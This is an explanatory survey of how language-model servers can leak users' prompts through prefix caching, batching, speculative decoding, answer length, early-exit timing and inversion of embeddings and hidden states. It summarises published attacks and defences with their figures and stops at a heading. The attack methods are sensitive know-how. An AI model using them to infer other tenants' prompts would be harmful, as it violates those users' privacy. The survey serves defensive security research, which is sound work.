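# How language-model servers can leak users' prompts through caching, batching and scheduling

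## What does a language-model server do with a prompt, and what can others observe?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most people use one hosted by a company, sending it text and receiving answers over the internet. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that few organisations have the processors, data and engineering needed to run such a model. It also stresses that the service is shared, with one system that groups the requests of many customers, stores work from their prompts for reuse and bills by usage. A tenant is a customer or user whose requests share a serving system with those of others. Sharing makes the service affordable but also gives other parties something to observe, and tenants' prompts may hold medical questions, contracts or unpublished code.

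### From arrival to answer

The prompt that reaches the model is usually longer than what the user typed. OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching says that its prompts start with a hidden system message from the company, followed by definitions of any tools the model may call, the application developer's instructions, and then the conversation. Software on the server splits this text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes and generates.

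A large service runs many copies of the model, so a gateway chooses a machine for each request, based on both the machines' load and the prompt's content. OpenAI's routing depends partly on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the prompt's opening tokens, so prompts with the same opening tend to reach the same machine. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) studies a commercial platform that first picks the few least loaded machines, then sends the request to the one that probably holds the most reusable work.

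Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes what happens next in the code of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. The program gives the request an identifier, records its arrival time and puts it in a waiting queue. It then works in steps, each time running the model once over a batch, a group of requests that the hardware processes together. The scheduler, the part of the server that decides which waiting requests run next, fills the batch up to a limit on the number of tokens. Requests that are already producing answers go first, and by default new ones follow in order of arrival.

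A new request begins with prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt. For each token, the model computes keys and values, which are lists of numbers it uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The server stores them in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. They take up a lot of memory. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues give a figure of roughly one megabyte per token, so a prompt of 4,000 tokens would take up about four gigabytes.

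Prefill ends with the first token of the answer. Decode produces the rest one token at a time, and for each new token the server reads the entire KV cache and adds one entry to it. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) explains that the two phases strain the hardware in different ways. Prefill handles many tokens at once, so arithmetic speed limits it. Decode handles only one token per request at a time but still has to fetch the stored keys and values, along with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so memory speed limits it. Most chat services stream the answer, sending each token as soon as it is generated.

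The delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer is the time to first token. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, split it into three parts:

T = g + Q + E

Here g is the time spent in the network and gateway, Q is the wait in the queue, and E is the duration of the steps that process the prompt. Q depends on what other tenants have sent. E depends on the length of the prompt and on how much of it the server can skip. It also depends on the other requests in the same steps, because all the work in a step starts and finishes together.

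Nixon and colleagues report on a trace of 6.12 billion requests from almost 315,000 users between April 2025 and April 2026. Time to first token grew mainly with the length of the prompt, and total duration with the length of the answer. Decode took most of the time, even though the trace contains about 14 input tokens for every output token.

### Why providers share machines and reuse prefixes

Batching makes decode more efficient because requests share each read of the model's weights. A machine must read all the weights to produce one token for one tenant, but the same read can produce thirty tokens if the machine decodes for thirty tenants in the same step. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) describes this as spreading the work of loading the model. It adds that modern servers use continuous batching, in which requests can join and leave a running batch, so a short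 answer doesn't have to wait for a long one to finish.

The drawback is that a long prompt joining a batch delays every tenant waiting for the next token from that step. Servers reduce this interference by splitting long prompts into chunks, or remove it by running prefill and decode on separate machines, which requires moving the KV cache between them.

Providers save more work through prefix caching, which reuses the KV cache of an earlier request when a new one begins with the same text. This works because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and those before it. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with translation requests. "Help me translate this sentence into English" and "Help me translate this sentence into French" share a prefix that runs up to the last word. "Translate this sentence into English" shares no prefix with either, because its first token differs.

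An example with invented numbers shows how much time caching can save. Suppose a travel company puts the same 4,000 tokens of instructions before every question, each question is 100 tokens long, and the server prefills 10,000 tokens per second. When one user asks about trains to Turin, the server processes all 4,100 tokens in 0.41 seconds. A minute later, another user asks about cancelling a hotel in Porto. The server already holds the keys and values for the instructions, so it processes only the 100 new tokens, which takes 0.01 seconds. The second user's answer starts 0.40 seconds earlier than it would have without the first user's request.

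If the instructions had been 40 tokens long, reuse would have saved at most 0.004 seconds, which ordinary network variation could easily hide. Nixon and colleagues also found that reuse shortened the time to first token most on long prompts and hardly at all on short ones.

vLLM matches prompts in blocks of 16 tokens by default. It labels each full block with a hash of the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. Changing one word therefore changes the label of its block and every later one, and reuse stops at the changed block. A request has a cache hit if its opening text has already been computed, and a miss if the server must compute it. An operator can also add a value called a cache salt to the hash of the first block, so that only requests with the same salt can reuse each other's work. Blocks stay cached after the request that created them ends, until the server needs the memory,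 and providers describe retention periods from about five minutes to 24 hours.

The savings are largest for coding agents, programs that call a model repeatedly while they edit and test software, because every call sends the whole history again. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, recorded about 4,300 sessions by 43 developers. In the median call, the server took about 119,000 tokens from the cache, processed 875 new ones and generated 214. Over the whole data set, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache, at roughly a tenth of the price of fresh ones. According to OpenAI's documentation, at its usual rates a prefix shared by ten requests costs 2.15 times the price of processing it once, compared with 10 times if it were processed separately for each request.

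Providers can get most of the savings from caching without sharing a cache between customers. A coding agent mostly reuses its own history, and Nixon and colleagues cite earlier work in which cache hits across users were rare. Sun and Xiao (2026) note in *Where the Savings Go* that commercial services generally confine reuse to one organisation, workspace or account. Requests from people who share an account, such as the users of the invented travel assistant, can still hit one another's cached text.

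### Recitation, side channels and faults

The phrase "prompt leak" covers events that have little in common. In the best-known kind, someone words a request so that the model prints its hidden instructions or a passage it memorised in training. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to extract training data this way and to establish whether a given document was in the training set. A request like this can only make the model output what it has learned or what is in its current prompt, so it cannot extract another user's prompt unless the provider has since trained on it.

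A side channel is information that a system reveals through its behavior, such as its timing, rather than through its intended output. In the travel example, the early start of the Porto answer is evidence that somebody recently used the same instructions, regardless of what the answer says. *SparLeak* (2026) makes the same distinction. It studies how a model's memory accesses on a shared graphics processor (GPU) can leak information without any request to the service, and contrasts this with attacks that use crafted prompts or read a model's outputs.

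When a bug delivers one customer's data to another in readable form, as happened to ChatGPT users in 2023, the recipient doesn't have to infer anything. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) traces that leak to the serving system and describes the isolation of users' data as an assumption that such systems depend on, often implicitly.

Side channels and faults belong together because both arise in the system that serves the model, so retraining the model fixes neither. Even if a model refuses every request for its instructions, the server's timing can still reveal them. Research on serving leaks therefore leaves recitation, in which the model itself repeats its prompt, to people who study models.

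### Who can observe what

Another tenant has an ordinary account and sees the tokens returned for its own requests, when each token arrives, the usage figures and the bill. The usage figures and the bill can reveal a cache hit without any timing measurements, because a service may report cached tokens or charge less for them. Unlike a passive observer, this tenant can also choose what to send and when. It cannot see other tenants' text or the internal state of the machines. A cache hit shows that some request used a text, and roughly when, but not who sent it.

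The boundary between tenants is imprecise because a provider tells customers apart only by account. A reseller may put many unrelated people behind one account, and a company may share one account among several teams.

Someone on the network path, such as the operator of an office network, can record the encrypted traffic between a user and a service, and often knows whose connection it is. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) assumes that this observer cannot decrypt the traffic, change it or break into either end. Encryption hides the contents of the packets but not their sizes and timing, and streaming turns an answer into a long series of small packets. The benchmark tests coarse inferences about which model is answering, what category of prompt the user sent, or what task a group of cooperating agents is working on.

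Software on the same machine as the model can observe traces that never reach a network. In a data centre, this may be another customer's program on the same GPU, the case *SparLeak* examines. On a personal computer, it may be any program running alongside a locally installed model, so running a model at home does not guarantee privacy. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines confidentiality failures in such consumer systems. If the system keeps programs out of one another's memory, the observer has to infer what the model has just done from changes in the state of shared components. The observer's main limitation is that it must already be running on the right machine.

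In an ordinary deployment, the operator can read prompts directly and needs no side channel. According to Zhou and colleagues, the provider and any intermediary that relays requests can see all prompts, outputs and service configuration, but not what stays on the customer's own devices. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) assumes an "honest-but-curious" provider, which runs the service faithfully but may analyse whatever it can see. It proposes keeping the plaintext inside a confidential virtual machine, whose running state the hardware cryptographically isolates from the provider. The operator then becomes an outside observer too, although it has an unusually good view of the data around the protected area. Customers need the provider's cooperation for this protection, as they do for every cryptographic or hardware defence against the provider that Zhou and colleagues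 reviewed.

### Noninterference and advantage

A list of known attacks is a poor definition of security, because the next attack will not be on it. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied a better one, which they called noninterference. A group of users G does not interfere with a group H if nothing that G does has any effect on what H can see. They model the system as a machine that receives a sequence w of commands from all its users. Write out(h, w) for what user h sees after that sequence, and w′ for the same sequence with every command from G struck out. Noninterference then requires

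out(h, w) = out(h, w′)

for every sequence w and every user h in H.

Whether a server passes Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference test depends on what counts as output. They include all the information that the system gives its users and exclude whatever users might learn by other means. If an engineer counts only the text of a server's replies as output, the server can pass the test and still leak information through its timing.

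Taken literally, the condition is also too strict for shared hardware, where a long prompt may slow other tenants down whatever it says. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao therefore compare two hypothetical worlds. In one, a customer sends a secret text; in the other, the same customer sends an equally long text that nobody else has used, and everything else is the same. The server hides the secret if everything other tenants observe afterwards has the same probability distribution in both worlds. This includes the arrival time of every token of every later request, the content of the replies, the usage figures, the bills and any refusals. Other tenants may learn that the customer was there, and perhaps how much the customer sent, but what they observe must not depend on the secret text.

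Even this version needs the extra condition that the length of the customer's answers does not vary with the text. Otherwise, a prompt answered with an essay would occupy the machine longer than one answered with a single word, and the difference could be observable even if no two customers shared a cache.

Real servers miss the ideal by some margin, and advantage measures the margin. Suppose that an observer looks at some timing and answers either "cached" or "not cached". The advantage ε is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the probability of answering "cached" when it is not. Guessing gives 0 and certainty gives 1. If the two cases are equally likely, the answer is correct with probability

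(1 + ε) / 2

In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao estimate advantages of up to 0.98 on a test server whose users shared a cache without protection, and of at most 0.07 with their defence in place. An advantage of 0.98 means answering correctly 99% of the time, and 0.07 means 53.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The assumption that the cases are equally likely matters a lot here. Take an observer who says "cached" for 99% of texts that are in the cache and for 1% of texts that are not, which is an advantage of 0.98. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only one in every thousand texts the observer tries is in the cache. In 1,000 tries, the observer can expect about one correct "cached" verdict and about ten false ones, so a "cached" verdict is right roughly 9% of the time. Even when the advantage is high, a "cached" verdict is much more reliable if there was already good reason to suspect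 that particular text than if the observer was guessing.

### Detecting a text and recovering one

For the same reason, learning whether a text is in the cache is a weaker result than recovering an unknown text. An observer who checks for a text must already have it, and learns only whether it is cached. Recovering an unknown text means finding it among all the possible texts, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single block of 16 tokens has about 10⁷⁵ possible contents. The target's blocks also have to stay in the cache through many attempts, which is why Sun and Xiao caution that membership, their word for a text's presence in the cache, does not imply extraction.

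Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, however, so language is far more predictable than that count suggests. A standard form with one blank for a city leaves perhaps a few hundred candidates. When an attacker knows the surrounding text and the secret part has few plausible values, a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal it. Wu and colleagues rebuilt whole prompts in the laboratory.

The implication is more dependable in the defender's direction, since a server that prevents detection also limits recovery. Sun and Xiao prove a bound for servers that use the content of a prompt only to look it up in the cache. Let the candidates have equal length and differ only in one stretch of text that fills whole blocks, let m be the probability of the likeliest candidate before any observation, and let the advantage be at most ε for that stretch. The observer then names the right candidate with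 probability at most

m + (1 − m) × 2ε

For ten equally likely candidates and an advantage of 0.05, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, compared with 10% for a blind guess. At an advantage of 0.98, it gives a number above 1, which doesn't limit the chance of a correct guess.

Detection can do harm even when the text is public. A hit on a published document shows that somebody has been working with it, and when. Hits on an application's standard instructions can show how widely people use it, or when a user already under suspicion is active.

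## Can the amount of computation a request takes reveal what it says?

A server can reveal something about a request even if it never reuses one customer's computation for another. Many methods for speeding up neural networks do less computation on easy inputs than on hard ones, so the time an answer takes depends on the input. Researchers first studied this privacy risk in early-exit networks, which can return an answer before an input has passed through every layer. In language models, similar timing differences arise from speculative decoding, where a small model drafts text for a large one to check, and from the length of the answers.

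### How early exit works

An image classifier passes a picture through a stack of layers, often dozens, and outputs a probability for each possible label. A few layers are enough to classify many pictures correctly, and running the rest wastes time and energy. An early-exit network, or multi-exit network, skips the remaining layers when the earlier ones seem to be enough.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, describe the standard design. Developers start with an ordinary network, the backbone, and attach small classifiers, called exits, to several of its intermediate layers. An input runs through the layers up to the first exit, where the classifier computes a probability for each label. If the highest probability is above a threshold τ, the network returns that label and stops. Otherwise the input continues to the next exit, and if necessary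 to the last layer. Input x therefore leaves at the first exit i where

max pᵢ(x) > τ

with pᵢ(x) standing for the probabilities computed at exit i. Raising the threshold generally makes the answers more accurate, but slower.

Later exits take longer to reach, and the differences are easy to measure. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, timed a common image network with six exits on a graphics processor. Answers took 0.41 milliseconds from the first exit and 1.96 from the last, with each successive exit adding about 0.3 milliseconds. The response time alone identified the exit in more than 99% of cases.

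Knowing which exit an input took from the network is harmless if the inputs that leave there have nothing sensitive in common. Under the definition in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2024), a timing channel exists whenever response times separate the inputs into at least two groups, but it threatens privacy only if the groups correlate with a sensitive attribute. In the paper's example, a network judges photographs of skin moles, and a fast answer meant the mole was much more likely to be benign.

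Suppose, as an invented example, that one mole in ten is malignant, and that 80% of benign moles but only 30% of malignant ones leave at the first exit. Even if the exchange is encrypted, an observer who sees a fast answer can lower the probability of malignancy from 10% to 4%, and one who sees a slow answer can raise it to 28%.

### From training data to individual queries

The earliest of these studies, by Li and colleagues, tested membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. Early exit at first seemed to protect against this. On one standard set of images, an existing attack was right 71% of the time against an ordinary network and 54% against the multi-exit version. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The multi-exit networks were less overfitted, meaning they had memorised less about their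 training examples.

Part of that benefit disappeared once the attacker also knew where each input had left the network. In one case, the success rate rose from 68% to 77%. Li and colleagues first gave the attacker the exits directly, then showed that the attacker could infer them almost perfectly from response times. Their defence, TimeGuard, delays predictions, which gives up some of the time that early exit saves, but the server still avoids the extra computation.

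*Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks* (Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann, 2023) examines what an eavesdropper can learn about a query when a network is divided between low-power sensors and other machines. An early exit changes the pattern of messages between the parts, and encryption doesn't hide that pattern. An eavesdropper could use it to infer the network's predictions with more than 1.85 times the accuracy of random guessing, and in some cases could infer over 80% of them. One of the paper's defences chooses exits partly at random, with odds that depend on the network's confidence. It gave statistically the same privacy as choosing exits uniformly at random, with better accuracy and little overhead.

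Akinsanya and Brennan extended the work to hosted models and to other adaptive networks, including ones that can skip layers or choose among several models. They tested six types of network on four data sets, some of them medical or demographic. Measuring timing made an observer up to 9.89 times as likely to infer an attribute of the input correctly. The importance of that gain depends on the observer's starting accuracy, since a guess that is right 5% of the time would still be wrong half the time after a tenfold improvement.

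They assume that the observer is another customer of the service who is on the victim's network, can time the encrypted traffic and knows when the victim sends a query. They also assume that the server answers queries one at a time. The batching common in language-model services would probably blur such measurements. In a follow-up, *FedLeaks*, Akinsanya and Brennan (2026) note that not all adaptive networks are vulnerable. They consider an adversary who can influence training when several parties train a model together.

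### Reading the exit from the hardware

If response time reveals which exit a request took, an obvious defence is to make every response take equally long. *MICRO25 GateBleed Presentation* (2026) describes the usual method of padding the shorter runs with dummy instructions. The slides accompany *GATEBLEED*, in which Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) report a signal that such padding can miss.

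The signal comes from power gating, which saves energy by switching off idle parts of a chip. Some Intel server processors contain a unit for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic in neural networks. This unit takes time to power back on, and the delay grows in stages the longer it has been idle. The first instruction after a long pause can take up to 20,000 extra clock cycles, or about seven microseconds on a 3 GHz processor.

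A program on the same processor core can time its own use of the unit and infer how recently another program used it, without measuring the other program's response time. An early exit leaves the unit idle sooner, and padding doesn't change this unless the dummy instructions also use the unit.

With this signal, Kalyanapu and colleagues identified which exit an image classifier used with 99.72% accuracy and 0.54% false positives. They also tested an early-exit transformer, the network type used in language models, and correctly determined whether an input had been in the model's training data 81% of the time. In a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, they identified the chosen expert every time, but this result depends on the experts doing different amounts of computation.

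The attacker must be running code on the right core, which is a much stronger requirement than watching a network. Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 against the most serious variants. Kalyanapu and colleagues consider the most practical defence to be switching off the matrix unit whenever the processor moves from one program to another. This raised power consumption by between 2% and 12%, depending on how often the processor changed programs.

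### A model prepared to leak

In most of this work, the attacker does not change the network and hopes that its exits correlate with something interesting. Tian and colleagues instead consider a malicious provider that supplies the model. They assume that trusted hardware or a contract keeps the provider from reading customers' inputs, the model's outputs and anything computed in between. The provider can still time each query, and before deployment it prepares the network so that inputs with a chosen property tend to leave at a particular exit.

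The property can be unrelated to the model's task. For instance, a network sold for estimating age could reveal which submitted photographs show white men. Tian and colleagues tried ten properties on four sets of images. They measured success by precision, the share of flagged images that had the property, and recall, the share of images with the property that the attack flagged. The F1 score combines the two into a number between 0 and 1.

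| Images | Property | Share of images | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals | Greyscale | 10% | 77% | 85% | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Everyday objects and animals | Speckle noise | 10% | 78% | 80% | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Everyday objects and animals | Gaussian noise | 10% | 78% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Faces, to identify a person | Young man | 14% | 93% | 81% | 0.86 | 0.24 |
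| Faces, to identify a person | White man | 15% | 96% | 79% | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Faces, to identify a person | Black-haired woman | 13% | 90% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Faces, to classify race | Child | 16% | 97% | 61% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Faces, to classify race | Older person | 19% | 89% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Breast tissue | Adenosis | 7% | 43% | 54% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Breast tissue | Fibroadenoma | 11% | 45% | 78% | 0.57 | 0.19 |

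The average F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.25 for the best baseline on each property. The baselines either guessed at random, which averages about 0.20, or used the exits of an unaltered network. An unaltered network's exits therefore revealed very little about these properties, and nearly all the leakage came from the provider's preparation.

The attack was weakest on the breast-tissue images, where more than half of the flagged images were false alarms. The first three properties are artificial, because the researchers added the noise or removed the colour themselves. But the attack was precise on faces. Customers would have had trouble noticing it, because the models' accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points and early exit saved nearly as much computation as before in eight of the ten cases.

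Tian and colleagues tested two defences, each on a single property. One randomly makes some inputs continue past an exit even when the classifier is confident. The other, which they only simulated, adds a random amount of dummy computation afterwards. Both defences lost more of the speed advantage as they reduced the attack's success further. Tian and colleagues also suggest retraining the model on trusted data or inspecting it before use, but they didn't test either.

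Most of the evidence on early exit comes from image classifiers. In these experiments, researchers inferred labels and properties from short lists of possibilities, but did not recover any sentence a user had typed. Developers have built early-exit language models, but most of the timing evidence for language models concerns speculative decoding and answer length.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses a second, much smaller model to speed up decode, which normally produces one token per pass. As Carlini and Nasr (2024) explain in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, the small model drafts several tokens one after another, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass, which takes far less time than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first mismatch and replaces the mismatched token with its own,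 and then the process repeats.

If the small model drafts k tokens in d milliseconds each, the check takes v milliseconds, and the answer advances by a tokens, the average time per token is

(k × d + v) / a

With k = 4, d = 5 and v = 40, again invented values, each round of drafting and checking takes 60 milliseconds. When a user asks the model to count upwards, the small model easily predicts the next numbers, so all four tokens survive the check, at an average of 15 milliseconds each. When the user asks for random numbers, the draft often fails at the first token, and the round produces only one token in 60 milliseconds, compared with 40 for the large model alone. Predictable text therefore arrives in quick bursts and unpredictable text more slowly, even if nobody else is using the server.

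The methods Carlini and Nasr found vulnerable all make the amount of work depend on the text. They point out that other methods, such as low-precision arithmetic, speed up every input alike, so they don't reveal the text in this way.

One experiment tested whether an observer on the network path, who sees only encrypted traffic, could infer the topic of a conversation. On a test server running open-source software, a simulated user asked for either medical advice or help with programming. After ten messages, a classifier identified the topic from the timing of the tokens between 89.5% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the method used to speed up the model. The classifier had only two topics to choose from, but it had not seen the individual questions before.

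Commercial services showed the same dependence in 2024. The GPT-4 model that OpenAI released in June 2023 answered easy and hard questions at the same speed, but the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy ones twice as fast. On the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr distinguished medical from programming questions with about 80% accuracy after a single reply. About half the time, they identified which of ten languages an answer was in. These website tests used message sizes as well as timing, so their accuracy can't be attributed to timing alone.

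A classifier trained on one day's timings could also become outdated. Against GPT-3.5, accuracy stayed high for weeks, then suddenly fell to the level of random guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. Carlini and Nasr reported their findings to OpenAI in January 2024 and to Anthropic that April.

They came closer to recovering text in a laboratory test with a more powerful attacker, who could add text to the victim's prompt but couldn't read the answer. The prompt contained a secret number. They used the timing to tell whether a guess at its first digit was right, with 97.2% success, by exploiting questions that the large model could answer and the small one could not. The attack requires partial control of the prompt, repeated requests and a secret in a known format, so the result is little evidence of what a passive eavesdropper could learn from an ordinary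 conversation.

Carlini and Nasr propose sending tokens at a constant rate as a defence. When no token is ready, the server sends an empty message, and when several are ready, the extra ones wait. Sending a message every 80 milliseconds added less than 10% to the traffic and delayed each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds on average. Sending one every 10 milliseconds caused almost no delay but increased traffic by 50% to 300%.

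### Counting accepted drafts

Network delays and server load can obscure timing. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used a steadier signal, the number of tokens the server produces in each pass. When a draft succeeds, the server sends several tokens together in one larger message, so an observer can estimate the number from the message's size without decrypting it.

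In one test scenario, a medical chatbot answers 50 known questions, and an eavesdropper has recorded the pattern for each question in advance. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The eavesdropper's accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% across four speculative-decoding schemes. Those results used a low temperature, which makes the model choose its words less randomly. At a high temperature, answers vary more between runs, and accuracy for the scheme with the 77.6% result fell to 24%.

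That weakest case was also the most realistic, with a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the user. Wei and colleagues compared their signal with timing there, using the same 50 questions. Guesses based on the gaps between messages were only 14.4% accurate, and 6.4% accurate when they simulated a busy server. The simulated load didn't affect the token counts. Timing may therefore be of little use for identifying one of 50 questions, even if it works well for telling two topics apart.

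The result also depends heavily on knowing the questions in advance. When ChatGPT rephrased them, accuracy fell to between about 19% and 40%, depending on the scheme. In another test, the eavesdropper had prepared only with a list of common diseases, and a guess counted as a success if it named a disease with similar symptoms. Guesses succeeded 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for random choices from the list. Such an eavesdropper would usually be wrong about any one patient but could still learn something about a large group.

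One scheme has a further leak because it copies its drafts from a store of earlier text instead of generating them with a small model. In the experiment, the store held 120,000 conversations. Whenever several tokens arrive together, the store must contain that sequence, so an ordinary user can tell which passages in the model's answers also appear in the store. Wei and colleagues confirmed about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours. They recommend filling such stores only with public text and anonymising any personal details, which removes the private data instead of disguising its use.

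Hiding the token counts adds more overhead, in either data or delay. Padding every message to 1,024 bytes reduced the eavesdropper to guessing, but multiplied the amount of data in the messages by 230. Adding a random amount of padding, up to 48 bytes, multiplied it by five to nine. This brought the eavesdropper's accuracy close to guessing for two of the three schemes tested, but left it at about 30% for the scheme that uses stored text. The server can instead collect tokens over several passes before sending them. Collecting them over 20 passes cut accuracy to roughly 10% for two schemes but only to 52% for the third, and users would see the text arrive in slow chunks.

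### The length of the answer

Even with speculative decoding switched off, an answer of 200 tokens takes longer to generate than one of 100. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) studied what an observer could learn from the number of tokens in an answer. The observer can count the tokens as they arrive if the service streams its answers, or estimate the number from the total time if it sends each answer in one piece. On the researchers' own machines, the correlation between time and token count was at least 0.987.

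The researchers first tried translation. A tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, often keeps words whole in common languages but breaks words in other languages into small fragments. In one of the models tested, Korean needed about twice as many tokens as other languages. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 30-token French sentence would take 0.6 seconds, and its 60-token Korean version would take 1.2 seconds.

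The observer knew the source language, the sizes of the encrypted request and answer, and the response time. With the user in Ohio and the server in Oregon, Zhang and colleagues used 50 translations by the same user to identify the target language from nine or twelve options, depending on the model. Average precision was between 75.8% and 83.2% on three models. Chinese and Russian were unmistakable, while Spanish, Italian and Portuguese were easy to confuse. In a test with exact token counts, precision for one model fell from 82.5% to 48% when the observer saw only one translation.

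The second experiment tested models that sort a text into one of two categories and explain their choice. A model may write longer explanations for one category than for the other. Using exact token counts, Zhang and colleagues inferred the category about 65% of the time for one open model, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose when the example explanations in the prompt exaggerated the model's own difference in length. Under those favourable conditions, they reached 74.7% accuracy against GPT-4o over the internet using timing alone. Time and token count had a correlation of only 0.37 on that service, so they had to correct for its changing speed.

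In tests on their own servers, the researchers processed one request at a time. They expect the relationship between time and length to hold under batching and speculative decoding, though with more noise, but they did not test this.

A server can hide the length completely only by making every answer take as long as the longest one expected. This added 93% to the average response time for the translation model that handled Korean inefficiently, and about 13% for the two models with more even tokenizers. A more even tokenizer would therefore reduce this delay, but replacing an existing model's tokenizer usually means retraining the model from scratch.

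For classification, Zhang and colleagues tried asking the model for a 60-word explanation. On three tasks with especially large differences in length, this reduced the observer's accuracy against GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9%, but accuracy against Google's Gemma 2 rose slightly, from 79.3% to 80.3%.

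## Can a prompt be rebuilt from the data a server holds while answering?

Timing and answer length can reveal a request's topic or language but rarely its wording. However, someone who has a copy of the model and obtains the numbers it computes while processing a prompt can often rebuild the prompt word for word. Researchers call this input recovery or inversion, and they have done it with several kinds of data that servers store or send to one another, including the KV cache.

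### Why the numbers retain the text

A language model starts by replacing each token with a list of numbers. Every layer then updates each token's list, drawing on the tokens before it. The updated lists are called hidden states, and the model calculates the keys and values in the KV cache from them. A file of hidden states contains thousands of decimals and no words, so an engineer may mistake it for anonymised data.

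No step in this process removes names or other personal details, because the answer may depend on them. If a user asks for a letter to a Mrs Okafor, the name has to stay in the numbers until the model writes it. The numbers also have ample room for it. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can specify any one of them. In the version with 8 billion parameters, the hidden state for one token at one layer is 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at the usual 16-bit precision.

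Having ample room in the data to encode a prompt doesn't guarantee that the prompt can be recovered, since a network could still turn many different prompts into the same numbers. Many researchers assumed that the deeper layers did this.

### Embeddings

An embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole passage. Programs compare embeddings to find passages with similar meanings, and companies often store them with an outside database provider without sending it the text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a provider could recover much of the text. The paper's software guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding and revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the stored one. The software has to be able to submit texts to the embedding model, as any customer can, but it doesn't need the model's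 weights.

The software exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages from embeddings made by an open model. With one of OpenAI's models, it recovered 61% of passages of about that length, but only 8% when the passages averaged 81 tokens. Longer passages are harder to recover because an embedding stays the same size however long the passage is.

A reconstruction with errors can still expose the most sensitive part of a text. Morris and colleagues tested hospital notes that were cut to 32 tokens and contained invented patient names. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

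Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same method to newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly, apart from capitalization, from an OpenAI model's embeddings and 31.6% from a Mistral model's. For general instructions, the rates were 24.5% and 18.5%. These figures don't show that newer embeddings are safer than those of 2023, because the texts were different and the software made fewer corrections.

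### Hidden states deep in the model

Hidden states grow with the prompt because the model computes a separate list of numbers for every token at every layer, so a long prompt doesn't have to fit into a fixed amount of space. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the text can also be recovered from later layers, where a model's representations become more abstract.

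Dong and colleagues first assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and the hidden states from one layer, and who searches for an input that would produce the same states. From the middle layer of Llama 3, they recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt with an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that every token matched. With the best settings, the average scores on the 25 longest prompts from each of two medical data sets were 0.98 and 0.97. The reconstructions of those long prompts all contained mistakes, but many were minor, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

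Prompts were harder to recover from deeper layers. For short prompts to the older Llama 2, which has 32 layers, the share recovered exactly fell from 53% at layer 2 to 32% at layer 16 and 4% at the last layer.

An attacker without the target model's weights can train a second model to turn hidden states back into text, if they can run their own examples through the target model and see the resulting states. This worked well when the victim's prompts resembled the examples. The second model recovered 61% of short instructions word for word when the prompts and examples came from the same data set, and 13% when they came from different ones. When trained on general text, it produced nothing meaningful for long programming prompts.

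### Models divided between several computers

In split or collaborative inference, several computers share the work of running a model. Each runs some of the layers and passes the resulting hidden states to the next. Petals, a system built by Hugging Face and Yandex, lets people pool their graphics processors to do this. Users can run the first layers on their own machine and send out only hidden states, which seems to protect the prompt. According to *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025), some developers of such systems acknowledged a risk but couldn't say how much the hidden states would reveal.

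In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a prompt a participant could rebuild by doing the assigned work and keeping a copy of the incoming data. They divided Llama-65B, a model with 65 billion parameters, among four participants and put the attacker last, after three quarters of the layers. The attacker recovered 88.4% of the tokens in one set of prompts, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method.

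Participants in such a system normally know the weights, since the models are open. Some users add small private adjustments to a public model, and each participant sees only the adjustments to its own layers. Even then, Qu and colleagues recovered 85.4% of the tokens.

### Are language models injective?

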